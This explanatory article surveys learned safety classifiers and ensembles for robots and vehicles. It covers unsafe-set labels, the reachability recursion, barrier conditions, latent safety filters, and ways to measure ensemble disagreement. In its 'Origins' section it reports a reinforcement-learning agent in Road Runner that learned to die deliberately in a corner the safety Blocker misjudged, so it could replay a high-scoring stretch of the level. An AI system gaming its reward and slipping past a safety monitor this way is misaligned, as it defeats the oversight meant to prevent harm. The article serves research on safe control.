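# Ensembles of Learned Safety Classifiers: Estimating Uncertainty about Unsafe States

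## Unsafe states, safety classifiers and two kinds of uncertainty

A safety classifier is a learned model that predicts whether a situation is dangerous or leads to danger. Engineers use them in robots and vehicles to stop an action before it does harm. A single classifier can be wrong with high confidence about situations unlike those in its training data. One remedy is to train several classifiers independently, as an ensemble, and treat their disagreement on an input as a sign that the training data don't determine whether the input is safe. The definition of an unsafe state comes from control theory, and the classifiers and ensembles come from machine learning.

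### The failure set and the unsafe set

A car approaches a crossing, and its sensors detect a parked van but not the cyclist hidden behind it. *OcclusionCBF* (2026), a paper on robots that move among hidden obstacles, describes how a controller that avoids only the obstacles detected so far can steer into a state where no available action prevents a collision once the hidden obstacle appears.

The state of a system is the set of variables that is enough to predict its behaviour. Here it includes the positions and speeds of the car and the cyclist. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, such as braking, to each state. The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, here those in which the car and cyclist touch. The unsafe set contains the failure set and all states from which failure can no longer be prevented.

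Suppose the car can only brake, at 6 metres per second squared, and the cyclist has stopped in its path at distance d. At speed v the car needs v²/12 metres to stop, so the state is unsafe whenever d is smaller than that. At a distance of 12 metres, any speed above 12 metres per second, about 43 km/h, is unsafe. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 18.75 metres to stop, so at that distance a crash is certain even though the car hasn't hit anything yet.

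*The Safety Filter*, a review of the field by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), gives the example of a drone that flies towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, describes a car whose steering is wrong for a fraction of a second. The car does not leave the track at once, but it may reach a state from which it cannot avoid doing so. When outcomes are partly random, the definition needs a probability and a time limit. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore counts a state as lost if failure within a fixed number of steps is unavoidable with high probability.

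### What a safety classifier takes in and puts out

A safety classifier takes a description of the state, or of the state and a proposed action, and outputs a single number, the safety score s, which is positive for safe and negative for unsafe. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score into a probability of safety, so a score of 0 gives 0.5 and a score of 4 gives 0.98. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the safe or unsafe labels on a set of examples.

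In practice the description is often a camera image, which may not show the hazard. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) reports on a simulated vehicle that can overheat in a hot region. The overheating is visible in colour images only after the vehicle has left that region, so a classifier trained on them detected the failure only then. The resulting safety policy stopped the vehicle inside the hot region, where the failure never became visible. With infrared images added, the policy accelerated the vehicle out of the region before it overheated.

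A high p can be unreliable even when the input is good. Training constrains the score only near the training examples, and elsewhere the score depends on how the model happens to extrapolate. A classifier trained on dry roads may have learned that 30 metres of clear road is ample at a given speed. On ice it can return the same high score for the same 30 metres, because no training example linked ice to longer stopping distances. A p of 0.98 measures how far the input lies on the safe side of the learned boundary, but not whether any training example was nearby.

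Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show the effect in simulation. Their car had to avoid a circular hazard and a rectangular one, using a learned model to predict the results of its actions. The training data contained no drives into the rectangle. When the model predicted such a drive, the imagined car jumped out of the hazard to a safe spot, so safety estimates based on these predictions were too favourable. In another test, a filter without an uncertainty estimate still classified unsafe states as safe even though the data included a few examples of failure, with 1,000 expert drives and 50 random ones that could run into an obstacle.

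### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could remove it. For example, the designers of a car that has never driven on snow do not know how it will brake there, but they could find out in a day of test drives. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world itself. Suppose that one in twenty pedestrians who wait at a certain kerb steps out without looking. More recordings will make this estimate more precise, but if nothing visible sets these pedestrians apart, no number of recordings will show which of them will step out next.

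The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. On snow, the designers can gather data in a simulator or on an empty test track, and keep the car away from snowy roads until they have done so. At the kerb, they have to decide whether a risk of one in twenty is acceptable, and make the car slow down if it is not. A system that treats all chance as ignorance avoids places that its data describe well. Treating ignorance as ordinary chance leads it to estimate a risk for which it has no evidence.

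Seo and colleagues tested the effect of separating the two kinds of uncertainty on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Without a filter, the arm failed in 41% of trials. A filter that reacted only to epistemic uncertainty cut failures to 20% and left 8% of trials unfinished. A filter that reacted to a mixture of both kinds cut failures to 18% but left 28% unfinished. Separating them therefore made the robot more useful but, on these figures, no safer. The models here predicted the next state rather than classifying safety, but the same choice arises for a filter built on classifiers.

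An ensemble offers a way to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Many different models fit the same training data about equally well. They all give roughly the right answer near the training examples but can differ elsewhere. Engineers therefore train several classifiers, the members of the ensemble, using different random starting values, for instance, and measure the spread of their outputs. If five members all return a p of 0.5, such states probably end badly about half the time in the data, which is aleatoric uncertainty. If they return 0.98, 0.95, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.02, the average is again 0.5, but the disagreement points to epistemic uncertainty. Members are not guaranteed to disagree on unfamiliar states, because they can extrapolate in similar ways.

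Current filters apply the same split to networks that predict motion. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) uses the noise that each network predicts as the aleatoric part and the spread of the networks' mean predictions as the epistemic part. Its filter keeps the system where the epistemic part is small.

### Reinforcement learning and safety filters

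Many of these systems learn their policy through reinforcement learning. An agent, the program that chooses actions, tries an action, receives a new state and a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to earn more reward over time. Without prior knowledge, it learns to avoid a harmful action only after trying that action or a similar one. Designers can subtract reward when the agent causes harm, or set a limit on the harm. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* that most such methods only encourage safety, with the policy respecting the limit on average and at the end of training but not throughout training.

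A safety filter, or shield, is separate from the nominal policy, which pursues the task. Hsu and colleagues describe a filter as a monitor and an intervention rule. The monitor checks each action the nominal policy proposes, and if it flags the action as unsafe, the intervention rule corrects the action or hands control to a fallback policy. An ideal filter allows every action that keeps the system out of the unsafe set and overrides all others. The nominal policy then does not need to be safe itself, and one filter can serve many tasks.

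If engineers have a model of the system with a finite number of states, they can compute such a filter. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an introductory article, sets out the procedure, which works backwards from failure:

1. Start with the failure set.
2. Add every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond so as to bring the system into the set.
3. Repeat until no further state qualifies.

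The result is the unsafe set of the model. In every state outside this set, the agent has at least one action that keeps it outside, whatever the environment does, so an agent that starts outside and takes only such actions never fails. This argument is the safety proof for a computed shield. The article's example is a delivery drone in a grid of buildings, where a cell is unsafe if the wind can push the drone into a wall whichever action the drone takes. If every action carries some risk, the shield can instead permit an action when the lowest achievable probability of failure within a set number of steps is below a chosen limit.

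The proof depends on the accuracy of the model. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) notes that a monitor is valid under assumptions about the dynamics, the disturbances and the perception system, and can misrepresent safety when those assumptions fail. The size of the state space is another obstacle. State-of-the-art shields handle billions of discrete states, but Hsu and colleagues put the limit for the standard numerical method on continuous systems at about six variables, and a single camera image has many thousands.

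A learned filter replaces the computed monitor with a trained network. It can work from images and does not need known equations of motion, but it lacks a proof of safety. Hsu and colleagues note that neural networks have been useful as monitors but warn that the resulting filters come with no guarantees. In *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters*, Tabbara and Sibai (2024) studied filters for driving from camera images. They considered formal verification of such filters infeasible and used ensembles to make them more reliable in practice.

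### Origins

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) introduced the learned danger signal to deep reinforcement learning. The researchers had noticed that agents kept repeating catastrophes they had already learned to avoid. Once an agent stops having accidents, accidents disappear from its recent training data, and the network forgets them. The researchers added a separate "fear model" that predicts the probability F of a catastrophe within k steps. It trains on equal shares of safe states and danger states (the last k states before each catastrophe), and it keeps the danger states permanently. The method subtracts λF from the agent's learning target, where λ is a fixed weight.

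On a toy task where the agent can fall off a hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. On the Atari game Seaquest, the fear model raised the reward but left the rate of catastrophes about the same. The choice of k also mattered. In a pole-balancing task, some fear models flagged only states already in the unsafe set, so their warnings came in the last five moves before a catastrophe, too late to correct course.

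In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person oversee an agent playing games for about 4.5 hours and block every catastrophic action. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate those decisions and took over. It let no catastrophe through in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. The researchers had chosen catastrophes that the agent could still avert at the last moment, which made the task easier because the Blocker did not have to recognise danger far ahead.

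An early Blocker for Road Runner failed after 16 million frames, when the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it. Dying there let it repeat a high-scoring part of the level. Saunders and colleagues presumed that the classifier misjudged this position because it looked unlike the others. Mislabelled examples seem to have contributed too, because correcting them and retraining cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

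The other difficulty was the amount of human time required. In Pong, the person saw a catastrophic action about once in every 166 observations. If the rate had been one in 100,000, collecting the same training set would have taken 110 days. Saunders and colleagues suggested calling the person back only when the agent nears unfamiliar states, which requires a way to detect them. *UniIntervene++* (2026) gives more of the person's role to a learned agent, which decides when to intervene, how to correct the action and when to return control, with human takeover as a backstop.

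In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) had already proposed a simple way to detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained several neural networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting values, and averaged the predicted probabilities. They also tried giving each network its own random resample of the data, but the results were worse because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. To test the method on unfamiliar inputs, they trained ensembles on handwritten digits and showed them letters. The averaged predictions became less certain as the number of networks grew, whereas a rival method, which switches off random parts of one network, still gave confident predictions for some of the letters. The networks' predictions differed least on the letter I, which looks like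 a 1.

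## What a safety classifier is trained to predict

A safety classifier learns to predict whatever its labels mark as "unsafe", and engineers can label the same recording in at least four ways. "Unsafe" can mean that the harm has already happened, that it will happen within H steps, that it will eventually happen if the current policy continues, or that no action can prevent it. If the label is unsuitable, the members of an ensemble can agree with one another and still warn too late.

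### Four labels for one car

Suppose a car ten metres from a wall can brake at 6 metres per second squared but cannot swerve. Its policy holds the speed constant until the wall is five metres away and then brakes fully. In this example, H corresponds to half a second.

| Speed | Failure now | Failure within 0.5 s | Eventual failure under this policy | Unavoidable failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | safe | safe | safe | safe |
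| 9 m/s | safe | safe | unsafe | safe |
| 12 m/s | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 25 m/s | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

At 9 metres per second the car needs 6.75 metres to stop, but its policy leaves only five metres for braking. It hits the wall after about 1.3 seconds, although braking at once would have prevented the crash. At 12 metres per second it needs 12 metres to stop, and the crash is already unavoidable 0.9 seconds before it happens.

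The label "failure now" is the easiest to assign, since a person or a sensor only has to recognise the harm itself. But it gives no warning, as the first column shows.

A recording also supplies the label for failure within H steps, since it shows whether a failure occurs in that time. If H covers half a second, the label misses the crash at 12 metres per second. If H covers a full second, the label includes that crash, and at a second and a half it also flags the car at 9 metres per second, which better driving could still save. As H grows, the label becomes the same as the one for eventual failure.

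Whether a state eventually leads to failure depends on the policy. If engineers correct the late braking, the correct label at 9 metres per second changes to safe, and the old data are mislabelled. Recordings also end, so they can't show whether a failure would have happened later. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, trained a classifier to predict eventual failure for a humanoid robot and had to assume that a robot still safe at the end of a recording would stay safe.

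The label that matches the unsafe set is unavoidable failure, which depends only on the car and the road. A single recording can't show that a failure was unavoidable, because a crash shows only that the actions taken failed, and other actions might have prevented it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses a practical substitute in a simulation of a ball in a maze. It counts an action as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or an obstacle during the action or during the full braking that follows. If the ball stops without touching anything, the action was safe, but steering might have prevented a contact that happened during braking, so the substitute errs towards caution.

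### The loss for binary labels

Let y be 1 for a safe example and 0 for an unsafe one, and let p be the classifier's predicted probability of safety. Training usually minimises the average cross-entropy loss:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

At a safety score of 4, where p is 0.98, the loss is 0.02 if the example is safe and 4.0 if it is unsafe, which is about 200 times as large. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is p − y, so training on an unsafe example, where y is 0, lowers the score in proportion to the probability of safety that the classifier assigned.

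If 70% of the examples with the same description are safe, the average loss on them is lowest when the classifier outputs p = 0.7. The output can therefore be read as a probability, but only if safe and unsafe examples appear in the training data in the same proportions as they occur in use.

### Too few unsafe examples

Safe and unsafe examples are rarely balanced. In the maze of Mootz and colleagues, where the ball moved at random, 16.8% of the recorded actions were hazards, and a competent policy fails far less often. If one state in a thousand is unsafe, a classifier that returns "safe" for every input is 99.9% accurate but never detects an unsafe state.

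Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, met this problem with a simulated four-legged robot, which fell less often as it learned to walk. They stored safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and drew 20% of every training batch from the safe buffer and 80% from the unsafe one. The unsafe buffer keeps old falls, which guards against the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues observed in 2016.

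Fixing the ratio of unsafe to safe training examples can bias the predicted risk. Suppose that 1% of the states met in use are unsafe, but 80% of the training examples are. The odds of "unsafe" in training are (80/20)/(1/99) = 396 times the odds in use, so a state with a true risk of 1% gets a predicted risk of 80%. Engineers can correct this by adding log 396, about 6, to the safety score. Otherwise, they have to treat the score as a ranking and choose the threshold for intervention separately.

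There is also a difficulty with the safe examples. If "unsafe" means that failure follows at some later time, nobody can certify that a given state and action will never lead to it. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, avoided the need for certified safe examples. Their classifier F learns to tell pairs of state and action on trajectories that ended in failure from pairs drawn at random from all trajectories, safe or not. Write x for a pair and u for the event that its trajectory ends in failure. The ideal classifier is then

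F(x) = P(x|u)P(u) / [P(x|u)P(u) + P(x)]

Dividing F by 1 − F cancels the denominator, and Bayes' theorem gives the risk:

F(x) / (1 − F(x)) = P(x|u)P(u) / P(x) = P(u|x)

An F of 1/3 means a risk of 1/2, and an F of 1/2 means certain failure, so Zhang and Guo restrict the output to between 0 and 1/2. The conversion is valid only if training weights the failure examples by P(u), the overall share of failures. If training weights both groups equally, the ratio overstates the risk by a factor of 1/P(u).

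The method ends a training run early when the predicted risk exceeds 0.9, and subtracts a multiple of the risk from the reward. On four simulated walking robots, with three runs each, it earned far more reward per violation than two other methods that use no model of the robot's motion. It did about as well as a method that does use one, slightly worse on two robots and better on the other two. The published algorithm stores as failure examples only the pairs at which a violation occurred, so it probably learns to predict something closer to failure at the next step than to eventual failure.

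### From failure now to unavoidable failure

A safety filter has to identify states from which failure is unavoidable, but the labels that are easy to get mark states where failure has already occurred. A recursion computes the first set of states from the second. It starts from a margin function l(s), which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. In hand-built systems, l is often the distance to the nearest obstacle.

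Suppose the system starts in s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on. The worst margin on the way is the minimum of l(s₀), l(s₁), l(s₂), …, and a negative minimum means that the system fails at some point. The safety value function V(s₀) is the largest such minimum that any choice of actions can achieve. The first term, l(s₀), does not depend on the actions, so it can be split off. What remains is the best achievable worst margin from the next state onward, which is V again. With f(s,a) for the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s, this gives

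V(s) = min{l(s), max over a of V(f(s,a))}

V is negative exactly in the unsafe set. The recursion is the numerical counterpart of the procedure for computing a shield.

A small example shows it at work. A robot stands on a path with five positions, A to E, that ends at a cliff. At A it can stay or step to B. At B it can step back to A or on to C. C and D are icy, so from there it slides to the next position whatever it does. E is over the edge. Starting from V = l, each sweep applies the recursion once to every position:

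| Position | Margin l | After sweep 1 | After sweep 2 | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Discounted, γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.52 | 0.68 |
| D | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| E | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first sweep, D receives min{1, −1} = −1 because its only successor is E. In the second, C receives min{2, −1} = −1. B keeps its value of 3 because the robot can still step back to A. Further sweeps change nothing. C and D have positive margins but negative values because the robot has not fallen yet but can no longer avoid falling.

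This worked because the sweeps started from l. The equation itself has other solutions. If every position starts at −1, the recursion returns −1 everywhere, even at A, where the robot could stand still for ever. A learning method that starts from random estimates could settle on such a solution. As *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, Fisac and colleagues introduced a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 in 2019 to make the value learnable from samples:

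V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{l(s), max over a of V(f(s,a))}

If two estimates of V differ by at most d, they differ by at most γd after one update. All starting points therefore converge to the same solution, so the false solution disappears. With γ = 0.9, the value of A rises from −1 to 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 in the first update, and eventually to 4.

The discount can also make an unsafe state count as safe. In the last column of the table, C has a value of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 0.68, even though a fall is certain from there. A γ of 0.9 gets all five signs right but would fail on a longer stretch of ice, with four icy positions instead of two. In practice, engineers choose γ very close to 1 or raise it towards 1 during training. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the margin itself by a factor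 that decays with time. This never changes the margin's sign, so a state from which failure is certain keeps a negative value however far off the failure is. Over an unlimited horizon, though, the value of every safe state shrinks to zero and no longer indicates how safe the state is.

The table also shows that learning is slow, because each sweep carries information about the cliff back only one position. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of this on a simulated humanoid robot. They learned the value of a fixed policy, so the recursion used the policy's own action instead of the best one. Learning with one-step discounted updates gave only 22% of the longest possible warning time on flat ground, and classified 49% of the states that led to a failure as safe. Chen and colleagues replaced the single step with the worst margin over a random number of future steps, 100 on average. The warning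 time rose to almost 100% of the maximum, and the share of missed states fell to 0.2%. On a real robot that had to avoid thrown balls, the new method gave 74% of the possible warning time, compared with 14% for the one-step method.

*LS³* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) had earlier used a recursive label that passes safety, rather than danger, back from later states to earlier ones. Its classifier, trained with cross-entropy on compressed camera images, recognised states from which a robot had completed its task. The robot might also have been able to succeed from a state on a failed attempt, so each state's training target was the larger of its own label and the classifier's discounted output for the next state. The method needed a second classifier, trained on examples of violations, to recognise forbidden states.

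### The barrier condition

A filter that corrects actions gently needs to know how quickly it may let safety decline. A discrete-time barrier function B answers that with a condition: in every state of the safe set, where B is positive, some action a must satisfy

B(f(s,a)) ≥ αB(s), with α at least 0 and less than 1

With an α of 0.9, B may lose at most a tenth of its value in one step. It can approach zero but never cross it, so a system that takes only actions satisfying this condition stays in the safe set forever. The safe set must not contain any failure states. The filter picks, among the actions that satisfy the condition, the one closest to the action the nominal policy proposed.

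*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) notes that a bare failure classifier does not in general satisfy this condition. On the icy path, a perfect classifier for current failure gives D a positive score and E a negative one. The only move from D leads to E, so no action keeps the score above α times D's score, for any permitted α. The classifier is correct about every state, but the robot cannot stay in the set of states with positive scores.

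The safety value function satisfies this condition. By the recursion, V(s) is never larger than the highest V among the next states, so some action leads to a state with a value of at least V(s). If V(s) is positive, that value is also at least αV(s). A learned V meets the condition only approximately, and it helps if the underlying margin function changes smoothly rather than jumping at the edge of the failure set.

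### Learning the unsafe set from camera images

The recursion needs a margin function and a model of the dynamics, and nobody can write down either for a robot that handles a bag of sweets. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes how to learn both from data. Its world model is a network that compresses camera images into a latent state and predicts how each action changes that state. A classifier on the latent states learned to recognise failures that had already happened, and its output served as the margin function. The classifier's loss averages over safe and failed examples separately, so the rarer group counts as much as the other. Reinforcement learning then computed V and a fallback policy from the discounted recursion (γ = 0.9999), using only the world model's predictions, so the robot did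 not have to fail again once the world model's data had been collected.

The researchers first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle. The car's state has only three variables, so they could compute the exact unsafe set and compare the filter's classifications with it. The filter worked from images and wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. With access to the true state instead of images, the same learning method had error rates of 1.1% and 0.8%, respectively. From 250 starting states where a perfect controller avoids a collision, the image-based fallback policy avoided one in 240 cases, and the policy with access to the true state did so in 246. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision.

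The second test shows how the failure set differs from the unsafe set. A simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over, though it was allowed to touch and tilt them. In one recorded failure, the learned value function turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier flagged only step 28, when they lay on the table.

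The researchers compared their filter with the unfiltered policy and with a safety critic called SQRL, which used the same world model and the same failure classifier. SQRL learns a discounted probability of failure and intervenes when it exceeds a limit. Each setting ran 50 times:

| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
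| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter failed in 10 runs, compared with 11 and 14 for the two versions of SQRL. Differences that small could be chance. The latent filter's clear advantage is that it achieved this failure rate while still letting the robot do its job, whereas the stricter SQRL prevented most of the lifts. SQRL's discounting may explain part of its sensitivity to the limit, since a failure that is certain to happen in n steps counts only as a risk of γⁿ.

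A real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random motion, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. Labelling took one researcher about two and a half hours, because each recording needed only a mark at the frame where the spill began. The researchers deliberately trained a bad policy, which lifted the bag by its closed end. It spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter, often losing most of the bag, and in 4 with the filter, losing a single sweet in 3 of those. A good policy lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter. The real-robot experiment had no safety-critic baseline.

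The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two of three kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar but that the world model mispredicted how they would move. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses how such model errors lead to false safety values. Its filter tracks how wrong the model's recent predictions were and uses the lowest safety value among all states within that margin of error.

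An error can also enter before any prediction, if the latent state omits the hazard. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of one obstacle, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The obstacle was visible in the images, but a classifier on the world model's latent state distinguished none of the pairs. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training raised the share of pairs distinguished to 10%. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels reached 86%, and its filter rejected about half as many safe actions at the same rate of missed hazards. The test covered one maze and one world model, so the figures may not carry over to the robot arm. The mechanism is general, though, because a world model learns to predict its own next latent state and can do that well while discarding a stationary obstacle.

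### Predicting failure within a fixed horizon

Learning V means solving a control problem as well as a classification problem. Predicting over a fixed horizon avoids the control problem, since the labels come straight from recordings. At every step, the safety critic of Ju and colleagues predicts whether a four-legged robot will stay upright for the next H steps.

Training adjusts the plain label in two ways. First, it weights a fall n steps ahead by 0.95ⁿ (0.77 at 5 steps, 0.28 at 25), because the robot might still have recovered. Second, it adds a term, modelled on the barrier condition, that penalises steep drops in the critic's score between successive safe states. The score should then decline gradually before a fall instead of dropping suddenly just before it. Five critics with different starting values form an ensemble, and the filter relies on the more pessimistic ones.

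Ju and colleagues compared the critic with a predictor modelled on SafeFall, an earlier method that labels only the last 100 milliseconds before a fall as unsafe. Under random shoves on flat ground, the critic warned an average of 30 steps (0.6 seconds) before a fall, compared with 12 steps for the SafeFall-style predictor. On uneven ground, which neither had seen in training, the critic warned 25 steps ahead and the predictor 17. On flat ground, the critic missed fewer failures (8% against 17%) but raised more false alarms (7% against 2%). The reported overall accuracies, 55 to 62%, are too low to be consistent with these error rates, so the warning times are the more useful result.

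A horizon of 25 steps (half a second) gave the best balance between staying upright and walking well under strong shoves. At 50 steps, the labels were noisier, the critic was harder to train, and the filter intervened so often that the robot performed worse. However, the paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5 steps, so it is unclear which horizon produced the main results.

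## Building the ensemble and measuring disagreement

The labels determine what each member of an ensemble learns. How informative the members' disagreement is depends on how engineers make them differ. Let s* be the score that unlimited suitable data would give an input. Member i then returns

sᵢ = s* + c + eᵢ

where c is the error that all members share and eᵢ is the member's own error, which averages zero across the ensemble. The spread of the scores depends only on the eᵢ, because s* and c are the same for every member. If five members return 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, their spread is equally small whether the correct score is 5 or −2. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) calls the two parts visible and invisible epistemic uncertainty. Engineers therefore want members that share as few sources of error as possible but are still accurate individually.

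### Ways to make members differ

| Members differ in | Members still share |
|---|---|
| Starting values and order of examples | Data, labels, architecture, training method |
| Resampled data | Gaps and labelling errors of the full dataset, architecture, training method |
| Architecture or pretrained encoder | Data and labels, often similar pretraining images |
| Training method | Data and labels |
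| Output heads on one body | All of the above, and the features that the body computes |

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to vary only the random starting values and the order of the examples, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found sufficient for good performance. In the experiments of *Deep Ensembles* (2019), networks with different starting values made different predictions. Methods that vary a single trained network, such as by switching off random parts of it, produced networks with quite different weights but similar predictions.

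Resampling gives each member its own random draw from the recordings. Each draw misses some examples, which matters most when unsafe ones are rare. If the dataset has 50 crashes, each member sees only about 32 of them. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) warns that such an ensemble can be worse than a single network trained on all the data. But unlike varying the starting values, resampling shows how much the classifier depends on which recordings happened to be made. *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026) separated the effects of the data and the starting values in networks that learn to solve physics equations, by training from several starting points on each of several datasets. An ensemble trained on one dataset gave a significantly different picture of the errors. Neither method can make up for conditions missing from the recordings,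 such as driving on snow.

Members with different architectures or pretrained image encoders can detect different features of the same image. Fine-tuning one encoder five times probably gives less variety, because all five copies start with the same features. *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) likewise points out that nothing guarantees uncorrelated errors in low-compute ensembles whose members start from one pretrained network.

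The design that needs the least computation has one network body with several small output layers, or heads. The body processes the camera image once, and each head computes its own score from the result. If the body discards information about a hazard, as the world model of Mootz and colleagues did with an obstacle in a maze, none of the heads can recover it. A related design, BatchEnsemble, shares the large weight matrices and gives each member a small set of multipliers for them. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) proposes starting these multipliers at mutually orthogonal values to make the members less alike.

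Engineers could also reward the members during training for disagreeing. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) tested this on roughly 600 ensembles. Rewarding disagreement consistently worsened the predictions of ensembles of large networks, because the members lost more accuracy than the ensemble gained from their diversity. Some loss of accuracy might still be acceptable in a safety monitor if its members disagreed more reliably on unfamiliar states.

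### Nine voters for harmful tweets

Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, designed an ensemble so that its members would fail on different inputs. They built it for a competition to classify harmful content in German tweets from a right-wing extremist network. This task resembles detecting unsafe states because the harmful classes are rare and look much like harmless ones. In each of the four subtasks, the largest class made up 87 to 97% of the examples.

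Nine fine-tuned language models vote on each tweet, and the label with the most votes wins. They form three branches of three voters each. The branches can differ in three ways:

- the language model, chosen from five
- the training method, in which the model either writes the label as text or passes its internal state to an added classification layer
- the training classes, which come from all four subtasks, from one subtask, or only from the rare classes of one subtask

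The three voters in a branch differ only in which four fifths of the data they trained on, so any two share three quarters of their training data.

The ensemble came first in all four subtasks. The scores below are macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 100, accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and gives every class equal weight, however rare. The first submission had only two branches, which used different language models but the same training method and classes.

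| Subtask | First submission (6 voters) | Best submission (9 voters) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to action | 89.17 | 89.56 |
| Attacks on the democratic order | 66.89 | 71.63 |
| Violence | 53.43 | 54.84 |
| Defamation | 78.61 | 83.02 |

Factors other than diversity may also explain the gains. The best submissions also had more voters, and the one for attacks on the democratic order used a much larger language model in two of its branches. Steigerwald and colleagues trained each voter only once, so they could not measure how much the scores vary by chance. On the violence subtask, the winning voters all used the same training method. Three later submissions that added a branch trained only on the rare classes did better in internal tests but scored only 50 to 51 in the competition.

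Designing voters to differ can also make their disagreement a less reliable measure of uncertainty. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.83 for calls to action but only 0.14 for attacks on the democratic order. In the second subtask, three of the nine voters had trained only on the rare classes and could not vote for the majority label, so they disagreed with the other six on every tweet those six considered harmless, however clear the case. This did little damage to the vote, since three votes can't overturn five. But to estimate epistemic uncertainty from the spread of votes, engineers would have to leave such voters out.

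### Three measures of disagreement

Let qᵢ = 1 − pᵢ be the probability of "unsafe" according to member i, and q̄ the average over all M members. The variance of the probabilities is

V = (1/M) Σ (qᵢ − q̄)²

The variance of the safety scores has the same form, with sᵢ in place of qᵢ. Mutual information compares entropies. The entropy of a probability q, in bits, is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

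It is 1 for a probability of 0.5 and 0 for certainty. The mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

I = H(q̄) − (1/M) Σ H(qᵢ)

The first term measures the total uncertainty about the label, and the second measures the average uncertainty that would remain if one knew which member to trust. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which member is right.

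If all five members of an ensemble return 0.5, the average prediction and each member's prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. If the members instead return 0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.95, the average is still 0.5 and its entropy is still 1 bit. But H(0.05) and H(0.95) are only 0.286 bits, so the members' average entropy is (4 × 0.286 + 1)/5 = 0.43 bits, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.43 = 0.57 bits. The table adds a third ensemble, whose scores are 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4.

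| Ensemble | Average unsafe probability | Variance of probabilities | Mutual information (bits) | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split between 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.162 | 0.57 | 2.63 |
| Scores from 4 to 12 | 0.004 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 2.83 |

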